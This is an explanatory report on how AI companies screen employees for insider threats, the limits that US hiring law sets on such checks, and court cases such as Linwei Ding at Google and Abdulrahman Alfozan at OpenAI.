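# Insider-Threat Screening at AI Companies and the Limits Set by Hiring Law

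## What insider screening is and when it happens

Insider screening, also called vetting, means checking people whom an organisation trusts, or is about to trust, with something valuable. Most checks happen before a new employee starts work, and for some jobs the employer repeats some of them later. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private employers, mostly in California, and must follow the same employment and privacy law as a shop or a hospital when they screen people. Google and Microsoft have run counter-espionage programmes for years, but *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, 2024) quotes John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official, as saying of some smaller AI firms that "they just haven't thought about it at all".

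An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, whether an employee, a contractor or someone on a vendor's staff. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses a similarly broad definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, which includes former staff, repair workers and people who know the organisation's future plans. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve it for a person who betrays, or intends to betray, the trust that came with access. The broad definition suits hiring better because an employer has to decide about people who have not yet done anything.

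### What an insider can take or damage

The most obvious thing to steal is the model itself. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work, since producing them takes a great deal of data, computing power and research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can train the copy further to remove its safety measures, and that the developer loses all control over it.

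Unlike a copied model, a copied training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Methods are also much harder to protect. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable could be revealed in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe would have little use for it, but could still sell it to a buyer who has them.

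Companies also use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some internal versions lack the safety filters that public versions have, so an employee could use one for a cyberattack or weapons research. An employee could also tamper with a model. According to Security Today's *CISA expands insider threat guidance* (2026), CISA warned in September 2026 that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Delaney and colleagues worry about such sabotage because AI companies increasingly use one model to help build the next, so a planted fault may pass to later models and be hard to trace.

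Executives' plans are the remaining target, and stealing them may not require computer access. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives use (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026).

### Four kinds of insider

People come to misuse their access by different routes, and the route largely decides which check has a chance of catching them.

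A planted insider already works for someone else when they apply. In what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call candidate placement, a capable state trains its own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it has picked a company to send them to. They judge the method costly but highly effective once the person is in place.

The recruited insider joins in good faith and changes sides later, for money, out of a grievance or out of conviction. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders in its case files, or 14.0%, and that competitors had recruited or induced 29. It also reports that 238 had worked with at least one outsider, so an insider with outside help was not necessarily recruited.

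An insider who acts under threat may have no history of misconduct and may never have wanted to harm the company. A foreign government can pressure an employee's relatives who still live under its rule, and anyone who knows that an employee has large debts can use the debts as pressure. Blackmailers can also create leverage by talking an employee into a small favour that seems harmless, revealing that it was a serious breach or even a crime, and threatening to report it unless the favours continue.

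Another kind of insider is the employee who leaves and takes files to a rival or to a company of his own. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that a Google engineer had begun stealing AI secrets shortly after a Chinese startup offered him a senior post. The case shows how easily the kinds of insider overlap, since a job offer can also be a way of recruiting a thief. Other departing employees take only what they remember, and may not realise which parts of that knowledge belong to the old employer.

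Checks before hiring bear mainly on planted insiders, so it matters how common they are. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, cites a study in which 76% of insider cases were self-initiated, meaning the person saw an opportunity and took it, and 6% came from deliberate infiltration. The article *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, in a British police magazine, dates the 6% figure to 2013 and concludes that most harmful insiders turn during their employment. Martin and Mercer agree that infiltration is less common, but warn that the best insiders may never be discovered and that organisations mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that nothing is wrong. Trained agents are presumably the hardest to find, so the true share of planted insiders is probably above 6%, though nobody can measure by how much. The share may well be higher still at AI companies, which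 hold more that a foreign state would want than most employers did in 2013.

### One hire in order

Take a researcher who applies to a San Francisco company for a job on the team that trains its models.

Her application contains the information she chooses to give, including her degrees, past employers, publications, and whether she may lawfully work in the United States or will need a visa. The company can check some of this against the public record, since papers and published code carry names and dates. In California, it cannot ask about criminal convictions at this stage.

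An interview shows whether a candidate has the skills she claims. It also shows whether she can talk in detail about the projects on her CV, which is a fair test of whether she worked on them. References add the opinions of people she picked. These checks do little to stop a planted candidate who was trained to pass them.

If the company wants to hire a candidate, it makes a conditional offer, which stands unless a later check turns up a lawful reason to withdraw it. The company may then ask about convictions and, within limits, health, which it could not do before the offer. This order also protects the candidate, because if the company withdraws the offer after a records search, she can tell that the record was the reason.

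Next, the company buys a background report from an outside firm, with the applicant's written permission. Martin and Mercer write that checks at this stage normally cover identity documents, official criminal records, and whether the applicant told the truth about her education and work. Some employers also look for serious money troubles, psychological vulnerabilities or known links to hostile groups. A report can expose an invented degree or a fraud conviction. It is poor at detecting the insiders just described, because a commercial firm cannot search intelligence files and no record exists of a bribe that nobody has offered yet. Turning her down because of the report is an adverse action under US law, so the company must give her a copy of the report before it does so.

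Like every new employee in the United States, she has to prove her identity and her right to work on or about her start date. She also states on a government form whether she is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Many employers first learn a person's immigration status for certain at this point. She also signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company gives her a laptop.

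Granting access is a separate decision from hiring, even when both happen on the same day. The company decides which code, documents and models the new employee can open. She can do little harm before then, so this is a sensible time for a more thorough check on the few people whose jobs involve the model weights or the most secret methods. Export law may also require the company to consider her immigration status again. At this level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for screening only in relevant roles, such as security and research that draws heavily on secret methods.

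After that, the company learns mostly from her conduct. It can repeat the records search every few years, ask people in sensitive jobs to report foreign travel and close relationships, look for unusual downloads, and give colleagues a confidential way to raise concerns. Her access tends to grow because nobody cancels her old permissions when she changes roles, which security staff call privilege creep. When she resigns, the company can cut off her accounts, recover its devices and remind her of what she signed. Recruitment, coercion and departure to a rival mostly happen in this period, so checks that stop at the start date miss them. At best, those checks may reveal something that would make her easier to recruit or threaten, such as debt.

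### Knowing more about people, or letting each person reach less

A company can reduce how much it has to trust its staff by learning more about them, so that it admits fewer dangerous people, and by limiting what any one person can access. Delaney and colleagues relate both methods to means, motive and opportunity, all of which an insider needs to do harm. Vetting gives evidence about motive, while access limits and logs of who used what give evidence about opportunity. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies confidentially tell regulators how they check people before hiring them for high-risk roles and roughly how many people hold each level of access.

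Under mild access limits, a team shares its secret research only with colleagues who need it for their work. A stricter company splits its secrets into compartments with a named list of people for each, or requires two people to act together to open the most sensitive material. At the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff in the most secret compartments work in only one compartment. These measures work against planted, recruited, coerced and departing insiders without the company having to tell one kind from another, and they also protect honest employees who fall for a trick. Carlin advises AI developers to start by listing their sensitive data and who can reach it, because doing so is inexpensive.

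Access limits slow work, since researchers who cannot see each other's results cannot build on them. Martin and Mercer write that access controls are never watertight and that a determined insider can usually find a way around them. Because researchers have to know the methods they work on, limits protect weights much better than methods, and a company that wants to keep its methods secret depends more heavily on the people who know them. The twenty specialists at the RAND study's 2025 workshop were most concerned about threats that work through people, including careless talk at conferences and parties. This is a small panel's opinion and not a count of thefts, but it fits the way methods spread. More vetting does not solve the problem either, as Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, above all from foreign agents.

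### Where the law comes in

Hiring law limits checks on people far more than it limits controls on access to files. Access controls depend on a person's job, while checks look into her history, relatives and background, which employers have long used to shut out people who would have done the work well. Some rules require an employer to tell the person about a check, get her consent, and let her see and dispute the result. Others limit what the employer may ask and when, including questions about convictions, health and political views and the use of lie-detector tests. Still others limit whom a check may single out. A company that runs the same check on every candidate for a job is much safer legally than one that checks only candidates with Chinese surnames. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that federal and California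 law bar OpenAI from refusing people work because of their nationality. In the article, Matt Knight, the company's head of security, accepted that hiring the best people "comes with some risks". The same rules apply to access limits based on nationality, which export law can push a company to set.

Much depends on three terms that people often confuse. National origin is the country that a person or her ancestors come from, so a woman born in Los Angeles to Iranian parents is of Iranian national origin even though she has always been an American. Citizenship is legal membership of a state. A man who was born in India and became a Canadian citizen still has Indian national origin. A foreign person, in US export law, is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum. The Canadian is a foreign person while he works in California on a temporary visa, but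 not once he becomes a permanent resident, even if he is still a Canadian citizen.

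## Known cases of insiders at AI companies

Court records are the best evidence of how insiders at AI companies behave, because accusers have to prove their allegations and defendants can respond. Two cases have much fuller records than the rest. In one, a jury convicted an engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets from Google. In the other, an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations at OpenAI. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerns an engineer who was leaving for a rival. The Saudi recruitment of Twitter staff and the North Koreans who took remote jobs under stolen names were mostly outside AI, but they show foreign government involvement more clearly than any AI case so far.

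### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He started on 13 May 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. His software helped graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains large AI models, so he had authorised access to confidential designs.

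According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023, by which time he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. He copied the contents of the files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those instead of the originals. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Monitoring systems often recognise a protected document by its labels or origin, and a new PDF made from a note would probably carry neither.

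The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train its models: its own AI chips, the systems built around them, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card. The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment did not include model weights. A thief could not run Google's AI with these files, but could save years in building the infrastructure to train a competing model.

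From 13 June 2022, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, sent Ding emails showing that he had been offered the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. The first upload was three weeks earlier, so the offer cannot simply have caused the theft, although the two men may already have been talking. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November he sent its members a document in which the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company, though his employment agreement barred him from outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

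Google had not noticed Ding's earlier uploads, but it detected one on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything he held, without mentioning the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

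Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. The company cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, finding the uploads of 2022 and 2023 about nineteen months after they began. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the door on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* identifies the colleague as an intern. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

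Google took reasonable precautions by ordinary standards. It restricted these documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, limited network access from China and had an alert for when an employee's login and door badge were in different places. The logs already contained the evidence, but nobody reviewed them until an outside event gave a reason to.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The 2025 indictment raised the trade-secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty of all fourteen. In the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, officials described the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

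Economic espionage, unlike theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft verdicts against Ding stand, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He noted that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

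Timing also weakened the prosecution's case. The judge asked what Ding intended when he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, but prosecutors' strongest evidence of a link to the state came from later. In November 2023 he cited Chinese government policy in a presentation, and at the end of that year he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that pays people to bring research to China. He wrote in his application that his product would help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. This shows that he was willing to use the state's support by then, but it is weak evidence of his purpose eighteen months earlier.

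On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The sentencing guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too light for a systematic theft. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

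### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been a U.S. permanent resident since 2020, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had worked at Meta, according to The Free Press Journal. The prosecutors' allegations described below have not yet been tested at trial.

According to the complaint, between mid-August and mid-September 2026 Alfozan used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, the usual location of staff meetings with outside partners, and one room's schedule for that day. During September, someone also used a chatbot account linked to his partner to ask how to build a recording device and access it remotely. The Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports these details and adds that cameras showed him near one executive conference room eight times that month. He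 had no authority to attend the meetings there.

On 30 September OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind the television in that room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the set. Company leaders used the room for their own meetings and for briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The team installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff found a similar recorder in it with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. OpenAI said it had no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data, and that its own AI had helped identify him.

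He had been recording for longer than the two days that the device was thought to have been in place. Investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings in September. Prosecutors put the total at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to filings reported by the Financial Times and relayed in the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Prosecutors also say he photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. He made AI transcripts, sorted them by date and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

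The Justice Department has charged him only with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. It has not charged him with theft of trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. In an October filing, however, prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wrote that the country needed him more than America did. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes that the filing did not accuse the royal of ordering any recording. Prosecutors later added that he had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister and had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

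Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. William Pernik, who spoke for him after the arrest, told The National (2026) that the allegations were completely out of character, and objected that Alfozan's birthplace had drawn more attention than the evidence. Curiosity about his own country's dealings with his employer could explain the searches, and an ambition to work in Saudi Arabia could explain the messages. Neither would explain hundreds of recordings, if the prosecutors are right about them. He might have made the recordings to become more valuable to a future employer or because he was under instructions, and the recordings alone do not show which.

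The courts have become more sceptical of the espionage theory as the case has gone on. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because Alfozan might flee, and found it noteworthy that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. They then told a hearing on 24 November that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. That leaves room for further charges, though having such material at home is not theft without intent. Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

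### xAI, Twitter and the North Korean remote workers

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI who worked on Grok, its chatbot. In a complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleged he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage that July, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, that it found the transfer in its security logs, and that he admitted taking material when confronted. A federal judge temporarily barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its files. The allegations are one side's claims in a civil suit, and xAI was competing with OpenAI for the same engineers. If they are true, the episode took a few days, compared with almost a year of copying in Ding's case, which gives a company very little time to react.

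The Twitter case shows more fully how a government can recruit an employee. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describes his recruitment. In June 2014, while giving visiting Saudi entrepreneurs a tour of the San Francisco office, he met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker first asked for things that were part of Abouammo's job, such as verifying the prince's account. In London that December, he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000, and discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

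Abouammo then used an internal tool to look up the email address and phone number behind that account several times. In February 2015 Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. Two more payments of the same size followed after Abouammo left the company in May. No surviving message shows Abouammo passing on the data, so the jury had to infer it from the look-ups and the money. Before leaving, he introduced a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to his Saudi contacts, and Alzabarah looked up the same account repeatedly after meeting Binasaker. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and took a job at the prince's foundation.

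A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, but the appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors had tried one of the six counts in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). That count concerned a false invoice he made for the FBI at his home in Seattle, and the ruling did not address whether he had worked for the Saudis.

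North Korea has used a different method, in which a worker, often in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a real American's name and personal details. The company mails a laptop to an accomplice in the United States, who keeps it running at home so that the worker can control it from abroad and seem to log in from an American address. In July 2025 a court sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for a scheme that affected 309 American businesses and earned more than $17 million. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, which goes to the North Korean state, but some also steal data, sometimes threatening to publish it unless they are paid.

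AI companies are plausible targets for North Korean remote-worker schemes because many hire remote programmers at high pay. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a case at a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. According to the court papers, a worker in one of these schemes opened the contractor's files in early 2024, including technical data under export control. The contractor does not build general-purpose models as OpenAI and Google do, and no prosecution has shown a North Korean worker inside a company that does.

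### What a check on the hiring date would have shown

The table compares each insider's known history with what an employer could lawfully have learned before the job began. Its entries for Alfozan and Li assume for the sake of argument that the allegations are true.

| Case | What a lawful check at hiring would probably have shown | What could have exposed the person later |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2019 | A real degree and real earlier jobs. The Chinese ventures did not exist until 2022 or later. | The upload logs; a check on outside business interests |
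| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2025 | Real degrees, well-known employers and permanent residence. Perhaps public signs of ties to Saudi technology, which are not misconduct. | Unusual questions about other people's meetings; a search of the room |
| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2024 | Nothing relevant. The alleged copying came in his last days at the company. | A review of downloads as soon as he resigned |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter, 2013 | A US citizen with no known Saudi handler. He met Binasaker a year later. | Look-ups of a critic's private data that his job did not require |
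| North Korean remote workers | A clean record, because it belonged to someone else. Meeting the person and comparing them with the documents could have stopped the hire. | Remote-control software; several companies' laptops at one address |

In the known cases, only the North Korean workers have been proved to be deceiving their employer when it hired them. Better checks before hiring would have helped most in those cases, but only if they tested whether the applicant was the person named in the records. In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to resist hackers, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. It discovered that he was a North Korean worker only when his new laptop began loading malicious software. The background check was accurate, but it covered the American whose identity he had stolen.

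Alfozan's case is the hardest to classify. Prosecutors say that his messages with the Saudi royal ran through 2025 and 2026, so some may date from before he joined OpenAI in July 2025, but an employer has no lawful way to read an applicant's private messages. OpenAI could have found that he had spoken of returning one day to the Saudi technology industry, as the Los Angeles Times reports. Many immigrants say similar things about their home countries, though, so rejecting him for it would have come close to rejecting him for being Saudi.

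Nationality would have been a poor screening criterion. Ding had been a permanent resident for about a year when the copying began, and Alfozan for about five when OpenAI hired him. Neither was then a foreign person under US export law, so a rule barring foreign persons from sensitive files would not have stopped them. Abouammo was a US citizen. A company that excluded everyone born abroad would have avoided hiring Ding and Alfozan, but it would also have lost a large part of its research staff, nearly all of them innocent.

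The right-hand column is more encouraging for employers because, in most of these cases, the company already held a record of the conduct and either did not look at it or looked late. A check on Ding's outside interests in the spring of 2023 might have found that a Chinese company was introducing him to investors as its chief technology officer. Some AI companies have tightened access to their secrets since these cases became public.

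### Spies whom nobody has caught

These cases are a biased sample in at least one way, because they include only people who were caught, most of whom made mistakes. Ding stored stolen files in an account run by the company he was stealing from, then spoke in public as the head of a rival. According to prosecutors, Alfozan left a recorder in a bag with his identity card. An insider who photographed a screen at home or remembered what he read would not leave this kind of evidence.

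The table makes hiring checks look worse than they are because it lists only their failures. Companies do not hire the applicants whom these checks expose, so those applicants never appear in a court case. A fair assessment would require knowing how many applicants companies turned away for false identities or hidden ties, which companies do not publish. Ding's case therefore does not show whether Google's hiring checks were useless or had stopped several worse candidates.

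Prosecutors and companies also decide which cases become public. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly rather than face a trial that could embarrass it or reveal more of its secrets. OpenAI did not tell the FBI when an outside hacker stole details of its research in 2023, and there is no reason to think that companies are more open about thefts by their own staff. Prosecutors choose where to look and what to charge, so if they look harder at thefts linked to China, Chinese defendants will make up a larger share of the cases than of the thieves.

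The classification of a case can change. A count of AI spies in February 2026 would have included Ding, whom a jury had just convicted of economic espionage for China. By September it would have excluded him, because what remained was theft for his own business. Alfozan could still be added if prosecutors bring heavier charges. With so few cases, one reclassification changes any percentage drawn from them.

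Some people who have worked in the industry think uncaught cases matter far more than caught ones. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has put the probability that spies are already inside at 90%. This is an opinion, and nobody has a count of undetected spies to check it against. There are indirect reasons to take it seriously: the secrets are worth a great deal to several states, the companies have hired fast, and the Twitter case shows that a government can recruit inside an American technology company within months. One reason to doubt it is that prosecutors have not yet won an espionage conviction that held up against anyone at a leading AI developer.

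Coxon's estimate could be right even if more than 99.9% of the staff were loyal. Suppose the leading companies together employ 10,000 people with useful access, and each independently has the same chance *p* of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy among them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000, which reaches 90% when *p* is about 0.023%, or roughly one person in 4,300. A company that responded to the estimate by distrusting a whole nationality would therefore be wrong about almost everyone it suspected.

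## What AI companies say they check

AI companies publish little about how they screen people. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, unnamed employees who talk to reporters, and job adverts. Company statements are on the record but usually vague. Unnamed employees give far more detail, but outsiders can't confirm it. An advert for an investigator suggests that a company wanted one, but doesn't show whether it hired one.

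### Stricter screening in 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and applicants more strictly because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised staff to reach company secrets. The report relied on unnamed people who worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, had also encouraged some of the companies it invests in to vet staff more closely. Saxena notes for the news site Asia Financial that US lawmakers had questioned Sequoia the year before about its investments in Chinese technology, so the firm may have had its own reasons to look careful.

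Neither account describes the new checks. H.R. McMaster, a former White House national security adviser who now advises technology companies on espionage, said only that the companies he dealt with were doing everything they could. The newspaper also noted fears of growing xenophobia at companies with many employees of Asian ancestry. Those fears would be easier to judge if outsiders knew whether the new checks covered every applicant or only some.

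The next report of a change at OpenAI came in July 2025, again from unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had introduced "enhanced vetting of staff" and stricter controls on sensitive information. The vetting was again not described, but the physical and computer security measures were described in detail. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI required fingerprint scans to enter some areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Its other systems could not reach outside networks without explicit approval.

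OpenAI had also divided secret projects into "tents", each open only to people the company had approved. Staff sometimes had to keep quiet in communal offices or move their conversations elsewhere. One person familiar with the rules complained that "you either had everything or nothing", and the company later refined them.

The 2025 changes sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a rival model that January. OpenAI claimed DeepSeek had used distillation, training one model on another model's answers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying that the episode made the company "much more rigorous". Yet anyone with an ordinary customer account can attempt distillation, so vetting staff does not prevent it. DeepSeek's release seems to have frightened OpenAI into fixing weaknesses it already knew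 about.

### Firms that sell screening for foreign influence

Several private firms now offer to screen employees for ties to foreign governments. Saxena describes Strider Technologies, which collects data on the methods foreign agents use against companies. The data cover Chinese talent programmes like the one Linwei Ding applied to while at Google. Strider's AI system then flags people for further screening.

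A flag of this kind presumably rests on an association that many innocent people also have, such as a past grant or a shared institution. One security analyst told the Financial Times that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could leave a person open to exploitation, even one who meant the company no harm. That may be so, but most immigrants who keep in touch with their parents have such ties too.

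Saxena gives no accuracy figure for Strider's system. A buyer would need to know what share of real agents the system flags and how many innocent people it flags. Strider would have trouble measuring that share, because nobody knows which of the people it passed are agents. Timing also limits the method. Ding applied more than four years after Google hired him, so a search on his hiring date could not have found the application, though a repeat search might have.

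Other sellers put less weight on checks made at hiring. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, a startup that uses AI to detect insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that employers traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust whatever they do, which misses threats that develop later. The known cases support him, although his company sells a way to detect such threats. In the same article, which Mint carried, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, said that catching one spy means there are "half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the number.

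The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, has recommended much deeper checks for companies whose work involves national security. According to the Chinese site Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic扩大反内鬼招聘* (2026), these include looking into applicants' social contacts, finances and social media, giving lie-detector tests where necessary, and regularly reviewing employees' finances. This is one executive's advice, and there is no evidence that any AI company follows all of it. The law also limits several of these checks.

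### Training and investigators in 2026

OpenAI trains its staff to watch for spies, according to unnamed people who described the sessions to the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, soon after Alfozan's arrest. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. The people said OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to put privacy screens on laptops they use on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners or kitchen staff. Some sessions cover agents who offer sex or romance. The newspaper reported that employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

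OpenAI said only that it has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. Security training could help an honest employee recognise a recruitment attempt early, before a small favour can be used as leverage against them. It does little to stop a planted insider, who attends the same sessions and learns what the company looks for.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited former government counter-espionage staff, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. The newspaper's source for each company was a person familiar with its plans. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, who joined in August 2025,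 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper on the record that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but gave no details.

The job adverts are more specific and describe work that begins after a person is hired. Huxiu summarises one for a senior investigator at OpenAI, who would run complex inquiries lasting months. The investigator would look for evidence in computer logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and examine suppliers as well as staff. The advert asks for at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

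Anthropic has advertised for an internal risk investigator to follow up technical alerts, study outside threats to employees and hold "sensitive interviews" with staff. In the advert, Anthropic puts "our people" ahead of data and infrastructure, and expects the investigator to use Claude, its own AI model, to work faster. A separate threat intelligence engineer would track the state hacking groups that target AI companies.

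Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses job adverts, counted 33 openings in this field at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. These numbers are small for companies with thousands of employees, and they cover openings rather than investigators at work. A former US Secret Service agent quoted by Huxiu says both companies struggle to fill the posts even at these salaries.

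The investigators look for leakers as well as spies. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. Huxiu, relaying foreign press reports, writes that the security team had opened the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three deny leaking, and wrote in an open letter that such dismissals were destroying the company's open culture. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The messages are gone, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Either way, such dismissals may make employees slower to report concerns to the security team, which depends on those reports to find spies.

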